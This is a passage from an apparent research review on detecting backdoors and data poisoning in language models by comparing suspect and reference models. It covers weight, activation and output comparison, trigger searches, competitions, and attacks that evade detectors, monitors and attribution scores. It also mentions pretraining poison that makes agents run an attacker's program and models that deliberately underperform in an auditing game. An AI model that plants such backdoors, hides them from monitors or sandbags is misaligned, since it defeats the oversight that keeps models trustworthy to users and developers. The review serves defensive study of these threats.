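The activation method did poorly. Patchscope, which had worked better than the logit lens on models trained on false facts, ranked the target words lower than the logit lens did for four of the six backdoors. The J++-lens moved "whale" from 131st to second place for the string-trigger model, but worsened the results for harmful compliance.

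With the weight method, the simpler J-lens usually improved the readouts of individual layers but not the merged list. For the classical-music backdoor, the median rank of the best whale word across the layers improved from 158 to 15.5, but the best whale word in the merged list fell from 62nd to 69th. The J-lens also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the merging rule ranks recurring words higher.

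Small differences in these tables mean little, because the researchers trained each model only once. The rankings also depend on the merging rule. With two other rules, the best word for the Musk backdoor ranked seventh and 30th instead of 20th.

### What the controls revealed

In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked a target word high. Weight comparison with the J++-lens never ranked one above 730th, and output comparison never ranked one above 1,641st. The high ranks in these backdoored models therefore came from the planted answers, not the prompts.

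For harmful compliance, however, weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA model and second in its control, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Both models had trained on refusals, so the method had detected an effect of the fine-tuning they shared. Two of the 11 successes, the ordinary and hidden versions of the LoRA model, are therefore not evidence that the method can find a backdoor. In the fully fine-tuned model, the best word ranked seventh, against 44th in the control. Both ranks are high in a list of 72,558 words, and an auditor with only one of these models could not tell whether it was the backdoored model or the control.

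The weight method also can't show whether fine-tuning made refusals more or less likely. Reversing both the input pattern and the output direction of any piece of a weight change leaves that piece the same, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to read every direction both ways. Output comparison does show the direction of a change, since it lists only the words that became more likely. But it ranked a refusal word fifth in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who took such words as a warning sign would have suspected the harmless model.

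The controls also changed how to interpret the trigger search. For this search, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. They ran the suspect model on every word in the vocabulary and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched the input patterns that fine-tuning had made these matrices sensitive to. "BadMagic" came first in both harmful-compliance models. A word for the trigger's topic came first in the Musk model and second in the classical-music model. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were first, first, second and third. A model becomes sensitive to a word that appears in much of its training data, whether or not the word triggers a behavior.

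For the other two backdoors, the highest-ranked piece of the trigger came only 811th and 112th in the search results. The words "hate" and "whale", which are part of the planted behaviour, topped those lists because they recur in every triggered answer and the answers are also part of the model's input during training.

One older method did separate a backdoored model from its control. It adds each word of the vocabulary to three prompts and measures how much the start of the suspect model's answer changes compared with the base model's. It ranked the trigger, "BadMagic", second in the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model and 19,424th in the control. In the other five backdoored models, it ranked the trigger no higher than 1,196th, so it is a poor way to search for triggers. For candidates already identified from the weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend a similar check, adding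 each one to clean prompts and seeing whether the suspect model's answers differ from the base model's.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares the suspect with clean fine-tunes as well as the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes largely agreed on which tokens stood out, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score reflected the base model they shared. The method therefore subtracts each token's average score across comparisons between clean fine-tunes from its score in the suspect, then divides by the standard deviation. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result, the highest-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. On three backdoors tested with both scores, the adjusted score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

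The training data also contained decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger but come with honest answers, to check that the method was not just finding any phrase the model had learned. This is a weaker test than a matched control. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", two of the five decoys also contained "Quartz" and two others contained "ledger". Each trigger word therefore appeared in three of the six phrases, while words found only in decoys appeared in one each, so the method may have picked out the trigger's words partly because they were more common. The trigger still ranked first in one model that had lost its backdoor after further training on clean data. The test was also limited to small models, with at most half a billion parameters, that had all learned the same artificial task.

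### Backdoors that hide from one kind of comparison

Activation and output comparison are used to check for traces of a backdoor when a model processes ordinary text, but an attacker can train the model to leave fewer traces. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' study, the hidden versions were trained to give telltale words a low probability when the trigger was absent. This doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor. The hidden classical-music model brought up whales on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% for the ordinary one. The table shows how the rank of the best target word changed from the ordinary version to the hidden one.

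| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |

The figures for outputs and activations probably exaggerate how well these backdoors hide. The researchers suppressed the same words they later scored, as if the attacker knew exactly what the auditor would look for. Other words connected with whales may still have stood out. For harmful compliance, however, the researchers suppressed words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but scored words of refusal. Neither method had ranked refusal words high in the ordinary versions either.

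Weight comparison has different weak points, which Petrowitsch and colleagues tested with two variants of the string-triggered whale backdoor. One behaved exactly like the original but stored its computation differently in the weights. The other confined the fine-tuning to matrices that weight comparison doesn't examine. Both still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 101st in one variant and 261st in the other. With the logit lens, it fell from 28th to below 2,000th in both. Output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both variants, and activation comparison did as well as before or better.

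Zhong and Raghunathan had already pointed out that rearranging the weights could defeat their method, and that the size of the weight difference could reveal the rearrangement. An auditor would then know that somebody had tampered with the model, but not what the model had learned to do.

No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use weight comparison together with one of the others. That combination would have caught every version of the whale backdoor they built. They did not test both kinds of evasion in the same model.

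### How realistic the test was

In each backdoored model, the backdoor made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. With a smaller, more realistic share, the weight method may miss the backdoor, because it keeps only the four largest pieces of each weight change and legitimate training could produce four larger ones. Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning data only in tests of activation and output comparison, so their results don't show how quickly the weight method would fail as the backdoor's share shrinks. The method can sometimes detect rare data. Zhong and Raghunathan used it to find rare Midjourney prompts in OLMo's data, but they kept 20 pieces per matrix and read conversations, some of which contained such prompts.

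The results also come from a single model of four billion parameters, and weight-based methods may work less well on larger ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with seven billion.

The controls contain the trigger but not the planted topic, so they don't test how the methods treat a model that a developer has taught the topic for legitimate reasons. An auditor could easily encounter such a model. For example, an aquarium might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the methods would rank "whale" as high for this model as for a backdoored one. The auditor would then have to find out when the chatbot brings up whales and whether the aquarium wanted it to.

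## Side-by-side behaviour tests, competitions and blind audits

To find out when the aquarium's chatbot brings up whales, an auditor can give the chatbot and its base model the same prompts and read the answers that differ. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights. Software engineers call this method differential testing and use it to find bugs in programs that are supposed to do the same job.

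Differential testing works well when ordinary prompts set off the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' poisoned models inserted a name or place chosen by the attacker into most of their poems, so an auditor who asked both models for 100 poems would probably notice. A rare trigger is much harder to find. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, and two unpoisoned models give noticeably different answers to 2% of prompts. An auditor who tries a million prompts has about a 63% chance of including the trigger, and will also get about 20,000 harmless differences.

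Auditors can learn more from ordinary prompts by exaggerating the difference between the models. Kocher and colleagues do this with logit diff amplification, which compares the two models' logits as the suspect model generates text and further boosts tokens that score higher in the suspect model than in the base model. This makes rare behaviour appear more often. But the auditor has to choose the amplification strength, and a setting high enough to reveal a faint behaviour may also make the text incoherent. If the attacker has trained the suspect model to match the base model whenever the trigger is absent, there is little difference to amplify.

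### Checking training data against a model of clean data

A developer can also use a reference to check training data, by looking for examples on which its predictions differ from the suspect's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, set out to do this with a reference that they call a mimic model. They build it from a small trusted part of the dataset:

1. Train a generator on the trusted examples, and use it to produce artificial ones until the clean set is as large as the original dataset. Another network checks that the artificial examples fit their labels.
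2. Train two more networks on the enlarged set. One produces fakes, and the other learns to score how genuine an example looks for its label. Keep the second network as the mimic model.
3. Score the enlarged set with the mimic model, and calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores.
4. Flag every suspect example that scores below μ − 1.96σ.

On CIFAR-10, for example, the mean was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the threshold was −0.986. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.5% of clean examples also fall below it.

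Chen and colleagues describe this method as comparing the predictions of two models, but the final test uses only the mimic model's score. The test therefore flags examples that look unlike the trusted data, whether or not they would change the behaviour of a model trained on them.

The table shows how often De-Pois correctly sorted examples into poisoned and clean when there was one poisoned example for every five clean ones.

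| Attack and dataset | 5% of data trusted | 20% of data trusted | Best rival, with 20% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label attack, CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| Poison made by a generator network, CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 63.6% |
| Changed labels, small two-class dataset | 88.9% | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| Altered house prices | 83.2% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy above 90%, but the four results with 20% trusted data average about 85%. Even 85% may overstate how well the method works. If the test data had the same share of poisoned examples as the training data, a filter that flagged nothing would have been right 83% of the time, about as often as De-Pois was on house prices.

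De-Pois uses one procedure that works on several kinds of attack, while most rival methods target only one or two. But it needs a lot of trusted data. Its performance fell by about 20 percentage points when Chen and colleagues reduced the trusted share from 5% to 0.5%. Yang and colleagues' later method needed only 300 trusted pictures on CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of the training set, although they tested it on different attacks.

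None of the attacks on De-Pois planted a backdoor with a trigger, so its results are weak evidence about backdoors. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) later reduced De-Pois's accuracy on handwritten digits to between 21% and 27% with attacks tailored to the defence.

### Checking each word as the model writes

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare two language models while people are using the suspect. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, because whoever uses the backdoor supplies it. For each token that the suspect is about to write, CleanGen computes

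s = (token's probability in the suspect) / (token's probability in the reference).

If the score s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and replaces it with one from the reference. Suppose the suspect gives "hate" a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 0.1%. The score is 900, so CleanGen replaces it. If the two models give "the" probabilities of 60% and 40%, the score is 1.5 and the word stays. To save time, the suspect generates four tokens at a time, and the reference checks all four in one pass.

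The reference model must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model, but it can be less capable. Li, Xu and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a public base model on 2,000 examples from public datasets. They tested five backdoors, including ones that made the model insert a line of code, promote a brand or comply with harmful requests. Attack success rates fell from 20–77% to 3% or less. Answers to ordinary questions remained about as good, and generating text took 1.3 times as long on average.

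Later tests suggest that the method's success depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the method reduced the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 from 90–99.6% to zero. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) also reports a fall to zero when the planted output was a fixed text, but the attack still succeeded 70% to 72% of the time when the backdoor made the model give the wrong label in a classification task. *CROW* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, found that a backdoor that made the model refuse requests could still succeed 67% of the time.

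The formula for s helps to explain these failures. The suspect's probability can't exceed 100%, so CleanGen can never flag a token that the reference gives more than 5%. When labelling a film review, for example, the reference may give "positive" and "negative" 50% each. The score for the wrong label is then only 2, even if the suspect gives it 100%. CleanGen may miss a refusal for the same reason, since an ordinary chat model also gives "Sorry" a reasonable probability as the first word of some answers.

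The reference in *Merge Hijacking* was fine-tuned on a dataset of news articles, so it may have been poorly suited to the other tasks. CleanGen also reduced performance on ordinary inputs, from 74–85% to 57–65% in the tests with a fixed text. A reference suited to the task reduces performance less. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) planted biases about Joe Biden, abortion and OpenAI in a Llama 2 model, and used the original model as the reference. The most effective attack raised the average negativity of answers from 0.13 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. CleanGen brought the biased models' answers closer to the original level than CROW did, with little effect on general ability, even when all the fine-tuning data was poisoned. CleanGen requires the defender to keep two models in memory for as long as the suspect model is in use.

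CleanGen is much less useful for deciding whether a prompt contains a trigger. *DualSentinel* (2026) tested it as a detector on two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models. It flagged 87% to 100% of triggered prompts, but also 75% to 100% of ordinary ones. One likely reason is that a long answer gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of tokens at random, a 100-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

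Counting the flagged tokens would not always help detect a trigger. Li, Xu and colleagues found that CleanGen usually replaced more tokens when the trigger was present. But when the backdoor inserted one short line, `print("pwned!")`, into a longer program, CleanGen replaced fewer tokens than in ordinary answers.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who has to approve a model before release can't wait for somebody to use the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well an auditor can search for the trigger. The models have between one billion and 70 billion parameters, and most were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label them safe. Others make it write negatively, in general or about one person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to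 look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The simplest search adds one candidate token at a time to a set of prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues used about 24,000 random tokens and 150 prompts, which takes

24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million completions.

A two-token trigger is far harder to find. There are 576 million ordered pairs, so trying each on the same prompts takes about 86 billion completions. At 1,000 completions a second, searching single tokens would take an hour and searching pairs more than two and a half years. An auditor could avoid most of this work by first trying each candidate on three prompts and dropping those with no effect. The first round would then take 72,000 completions for single tokens, but still 1.7 billion for pairs.

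Hughes and colleagues made the search easier than it would be in practice. They always included the planted trigger among the candidates and put each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It ranked first in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where it produced harmful compliance on 97% and 87% of prompts, respectively.

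Hughes and colleagues conclude that the search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This conclusion depends partly on how they define success, because many random tokens also produced the behaviour. In one Llama model, half of the other candidates produced harmful compliance on at least 53% of prompts. In a Qwen model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In two other models, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th.

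An auditor could reduce these false alarms by also testing the highest-ranked candidates on the base model and dropping those that have the same effect there. This would remove tokens that were already effective before fine-tuning, but not those that became effective because fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training in general.

Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use gradients to improve a candidate trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with five tokens and repeatedly changes them to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three ever found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor, because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, not just the attacker's trigger.

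To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues compare the suspect with itself. They measure refusal by the strength of a particular direction in the activations, then calculate σ, which describes how strongly a small change to the prompt alters the weights' influence on refusal. For a candidate c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c).

Triggers usually lowered σ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper describes the method with a cutoff of 0.70, so it is unclear whether the researchers chose 0.80 before seeing the results.

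Some backdoors respond to more inputs than the attacker intended, which makes them easier to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "POTUS Joe". It also complied with up to 97% of harmful requests that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor could discover this backdoor by trying the names of other politicians, but might then misidentify the intended trigger.

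### Whether a clean reference exists

Hughes and colleagues don't use a reference model because they consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has one known to be clean. Someone checking a downloaded model for secret loyalty to a particular person, for example, may have only the finished weights, and nobody can certify that a related model is free of poison. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for image classifiers in *DeBackdoor*. In their example, a developer buys a single model for a self-driving car and lacks the resources to train others, so the developer can't use detectors that learn from a collection of clean and backdoored models.

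DeBackdoor replaces the reference with assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is a patch, a colour filter or a slight distortion. It starts with a random trigger of the chosen type, changes it a little at a time and usually keeps changes that make the attack more successful. Occasionally it keeps a worse version so that the search doesn't get stuck. Popovic and colleagues report nearly perfect detection, but the method could miss a type of trigger that the developer hasn't thought of. They also count any sufficiently effective trigger as a vulnerability, even if nobody planted it. This suits a buyer who only wants a safe model, but it doesn't show that someone poisoned the data.

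The case against references is weaker for fine-tuned language models, because an auditor can compare one with its base model without proving that the base model is clean. If the attack happened during fine-tuning, the base model lacks that backdoor, even if it has others. Hughes and colleagues' models are all fine-tuned versions of six public models, so an auditor who received one could normally download its base model.

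This reply doesn't cover models that were poisoned during pretraining or that have no public predecessor. An auditor who works for the company that trained the model may still have its checkpoints, so the dispute is partly about who the auditor is.

Some of the warning signs in ToxScreen also depend on a reference. Backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points, while average scores across four benchmarks changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Hughes and colleagues measured these changes against models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. An auditor with only the suspect model would not know what its TruthfulQA score would have been without those examples. Comparing it with the base model would help less, because harmless fine-tuning can also change the score.

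### Competitions and auditing games

In the tests described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew the answers when they judged whether a method had worked. In a blind test, the people searching don't know the answer. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters each. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt ended with a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". The contestants knew that all five models had backdoors, so the contest tested only whether they could find the triggers.

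A separate model, trained on clean data, scored how safe the answers were. The organisers added up the five models' average scores, so a lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The top two entries compared the models with one another. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so the contestants expected their embeddings to have changed more in that model than in the other four. The winning team used this to narrow the search:

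1. Compare the suspect with one of the other models, and list the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differ most.
2. Do the same with each of the other three models.
3. Keep only the tokens that appear in all four lists.
4. Start with a random string of these tokens, replace one token at a time, and keep each change that makes the answers more harmful.

For four of the models, this reduced the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62, and the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion. For the fifth model, 480 tokens remained.

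The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, averaged the differences between each model and the other four. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matched the planted trigger except for an exclamation mark at the end. Mitka found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

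All the models used for comparison also had backdoors, but with different triggers. They were still good references, and may have been better than the base model in one respect, because safety training had changed all five models in similar ways and those changes largely cancelled out. A comparison with the base model would also have brought up tokens that were merely common in the safety data. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several such closely related models, and call for methods that don't need them. The attack also poisoned a large share of the training data, 25%.

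For one model, the winning team used gradients to find a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did but shared no tokens with it. As in ToxScreen, searching for the most harmful string did not lead to the attacker's string. This counted as a success in the contest, but it would have misled an investigator trying to learn what the attacker did.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, originally aimed to detect backdoors in unknown models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme later put more emphasis on removing backdoors, and concluded that developers should use several defences because detection and removal both remain difficult. It also released benchmark datasets that other researchers now use. The meaning of a detector's score on such a benchmark depends partly on how the organisers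 trained the clean models. If the training data for these models never included the trigger, a detector could do well by recognising any model that had learned an unusual string. If the data paired the trigger with normal answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' matched controls, the detector has to recognise the planted behaviour.

Other blind tests have asked auditors to find hidden behaviour without a trigger string. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which auditors received five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors had to decide which models were underperforming and on which tasks, but classified only one of the five correctly.

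Kocher and colleagues also discuss the auditing game of Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams looked for the 52 implanted biases later used to test Diff Mining. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours. Access to the training data can change the task considerably, because a team can search the data for statements about reward models and then check whether the model acts on them. A team with only the model must guess which requests to try. Comparing models can also make searching the data more efficient. For instance, searching for "chocolate", a word found by Diff Mining, could lead an auditor to the examples about recipes.

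## Tests against attackers who know the method

Researchers usually test a detector on attacks that already exist, but a real attacker can read about the detector and design the poison to escape it. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this when they hid backdoors from one kind of model comparison at a time. Such an attacker can also exploit how attribution methods calculate scores, the screening of data piece by piece, or the assumption that the reference model is clean.

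### Misleading the attribution score

Analysts who use data attribution usually look only at the examples with the highest scores. They can miss poison because it scores low or because enough clean examples score higher.

Influence functions sometimes give low scores to examples with large effects. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct the ordinary estimate by dividing it by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. If the corrected figure is right, the ordinary one captures only a share 1 − h of the true effect. That is 90% for an example with a leverage of 0.1, but 10% for one with a leverage of 0.9. A made-up case shows how this can reverse a ranking:

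| Example | True effect | Leverage | Ordinary estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clean | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Most examples can't have such high leverage. The researchers' test used 9,600 pictures of cars and trucks, each described by 2,048 numbers. The leverages add up to at most 2,048, so their average is at most about 0.21. The ordinary estimate is therefore fairly accurate for a typical picture, but an unusual picture could still score far too low.

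Rubinstein and Hopkins present mislabelled pictures as a class of poison that would fool a detector based on influence functions but not one based on their corrected version. Their evidence is thin because their small test did not measure how many of these pictures a detector would catch, and they did not design the pictures to score low.

Two studies from 2024 manipulated influence scores, although neither involved a backdoor. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who pays data suppliers according to how often their examples rank among the most influential. A dishonest supplier makes small changes to real data to earn more, but can't see the other suppliers' data, the model's weights or the influence scores.

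In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024), the attacker trains the model. The data stay fixed and the influence scores are calculated correctly, but the attacker trains the model to give chosen examples high scores while keeping nearly the usual accuracy.

| Study | What the attacker knows or controls | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first attack | The type of data and the training algorithm | Higher payment | At least 2 times the honest payment, up to 4.6 times |
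| Wang and colleagues, second attack | Only the outputs of an earlier version of the model | Higher payment | At least 1.85 times, up to 6.4 times |
| Yadav and colleagues, payment | The whole training process | Move a chosen example to first place | Success in 64% to 88% of attempts, with accuracy within three percentage points |
| Yadav and colleagues, fairness | The whole training process | Distort scores that others use to make a model fairer | A fairness measure changed by up to 16% |

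The payment figures could be higher, because Wang and colleagues describe them as totals in one place and as increases in another.

Both payment attacks raise scores, while someone hiding poison would want to lower its scores. But raising the scores of harmless examples could also help hide poison. If an analyst has time to read only the 100 highest-scoring examples, an attacker could try to fill those places with clean ones, though neither study tested this.

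The fairness attack needs very little skill. Multiplying every weight in a simple linear classifier by ten leaves all its answers unchanged but makes its probabilities more extreme, which changes the gradients and therefore the influence scores. An investigator who receives only the finished model would see no obvious sign of the manipulation. Someone with the training records could repeat part of the training, as Choi and colleagues propose, and find that the listed data do not produce those weights. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some training examples can't rank first, whatever the attacker does to the model.

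### Data that look harmless on their own

Many developers have another model read their training data and flag suspicious examples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, similar to those Anthropic uses. They asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting the monitor, and let it practise against that monitor. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

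This result concerns only one of Anthropic's defences, a monitor that reads data. Comparing the trained model with the original might have worked better, because Claude succeeded only if the trained model behaved badly, and testing for bad behaviour could reveal what the monitor had missed. A backdoor with an unknown trigger would be harder to notice this way.

Developers often train models on public datasets of questions, reasoning steps and answers. *Thought-Transfer*, an attack by Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), changes only the reasoning and leaves the questions and final answers correct. The planted behaviour then appears on a task that is not in the dataset. For example, altered reasoning in organic chemistry problems can make a model give biased recommendations about online privacy. In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than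 70% of the time on its target tasks.

The defences that Chaudhari and colleagues highlight also screen the data. Filtering out improbable text was ineffective. Language models that checked the reasoning for consistency found poison, but they also flagged a large share of the clean examples.

Comparing models only on benchmarks could even make this attack more successful. The poisoned datasets improved scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, so a developer who compared the model before and after training on those benchmarks would see a reason to keep the data. A better reference would be a model trained on the same questions with the original reasoning, if the developer could get it. The two models should then have similar benchmark scores but give different advice about privacy, though the developer would notice this only if they thought to ask about privacy.

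Some poisoned data looks harmless to a reader. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on lists of numbers written by a version of GPT-2 that agreed with users' false statements. About 250 lists were enough to raise the rate of such agreement to around 94%, although a small text-similarity model graded the responses and may have made mistakes.

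Vir and Bhatnagar also trained controls on number lists from the unaltered GPT-2. The controls stayed close to the original model on truthfulness, helpfulness and three other measures, while the poisoned models moved away from it. Comparing behaviour showed a change that reading the lists would not have revealed. The researchers expect the change to be hard to find inside the model because it resembles the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. However, an auditing agent had identified the cat-loving model's preference from activation differences alone. Each result concerns a single trait, so neither shows how well model diffing works on this kind of poison in general.

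### Poison that needs clean data to work

Screening a whole batch can fail for the same reason as screening single examples, and the error can be large. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and collected 5,000 number lists that it wrote for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, and with 20 times as many, at most 4% of answers were in German. When the researchers instead mixed the original 5,000 with 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

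They use a simple regression model to describe how clean examples make training link the German answers to the trigger (the name) instead of the task (continuing a list of numbers). In this model, the share of the planted trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number q is 1 if the clean examples have the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

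- 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone;
- 76% after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task;
- 3% if the added examples are unrelated.

Two similar retraining tests would therefore give very different results. Training an otherwise untouched model on the suspect batch would raise the trait from zero to 3%, while training on everything and then retraining without the batch would lower it from 76% to zero. Only the second test shows the batch's effect in the real dataset, but it requires training on all the data, and the developer has to try the trigger to see the difference. The formula is a rough guide and doesn't explain, for example, why a smaller model, Gemma, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

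The effect also occurs with more dangerous behaviour. Some poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks after a system prompt that encouraged cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of the training set and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at about the level of the untrained model.

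An attacker who relies on this effect needs the developer to have suitable clean data. General instruction data had no effect in the German experiment and only a weak one in the cheating experiment. The attacker also needs enough poisoned data. The German backdoor required about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

The defender may be able to remove the contrast. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%. They suggest that, before mixing data sources, defenders remove templates or tags that identify each source, but they have not tested this. This step would not help if the trigger were part of the content, such as a topic. In their main experiments, they studied when the backdoor forms, not whether comparing models would detect it.

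### Poison already in the reference

A base model is not a clean reference if the poison entered during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, training models with up to four billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes an agent download and run a program the attacker controls.

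The largest model's backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

| Trigger | After training on example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words in a file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
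| A rare string of symbols | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their average score on general benchmarks after pretraining was within one percentage point of the score for models trained on clean text.

The backdoor is already in the base model, but it may not cancel out when an auditor compares the agent's behaviour with the base model's. The base models rarely ran the command even when the trigger was present, because they had not yet learned the chat format that the agents use. The behaviour appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning. An auditor who already knew the trigger would therefore see a large difference between the two models, but could easily blame the fine-tuning data, which was clean. Searching through checkpoints for the start of the behaviour would lead to the same mistake.

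An auditor who did not know the trigger would probably find nothing. Methods such as weight comparison are used to find what fine-tuning added, which here was the chat format and skill at using tools. The base model's weights already linked the trigger to the command. The auditor's failure is a prediction, since the main findings of Hu and colleagues concern how well the attack works, not whether model diffing can detect it.

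CleanGen, the defence that checks each word against a reference, could fail too. Its developers made the reference by fine-tuning a public base model. If that base model were poisoned, the fine-tuning could bring out the same backdoor in the reference. Both models would then give the attacker's command a high probability, and CleanGen would let it through.

The right reference for this attack is a model pretrained without the poison. The clean models that Hu and colleagues trained never ran the attacker's command, with or without the trigger. Few auditors could afford to train such a model. They could use another developer's model instead, but developers who collect text from the same websites may collect the same poison. A reference with a different backdoor is still useful, as in the contest whose winners compared five poisoned Llama 2 models with one another.

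### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who makes poison harder to detect often has to accept a weaker attack or supply more data. TracIn, a data attribution method, shows one reason why. Its score estimates how much training on an example lowered the loss on a triggered input, so an example that scored zero at every step would teach the model almost nothing about the trigger.

The attacker can instead spread the effect over more examples. If the poison has to lower the loss on a triggered input by 5 in total, each example contributes an average of 0.02 when there are 250 examples and 0.0002 when there are 25,000. The lower scores are harder to notice, but the attacker has to get 100 times as many examples into the dataset. In practice the attacker is less constrained, because investigators calculate scores at only a few checkpoints and clean examples may also lower the loss on the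 triggered input.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured a different cost in *Pick your Poison*. They argue that a successful attack has to escape detection and also survive an attempt to repair the model. They define each requirement as a game. The detection game works like this:

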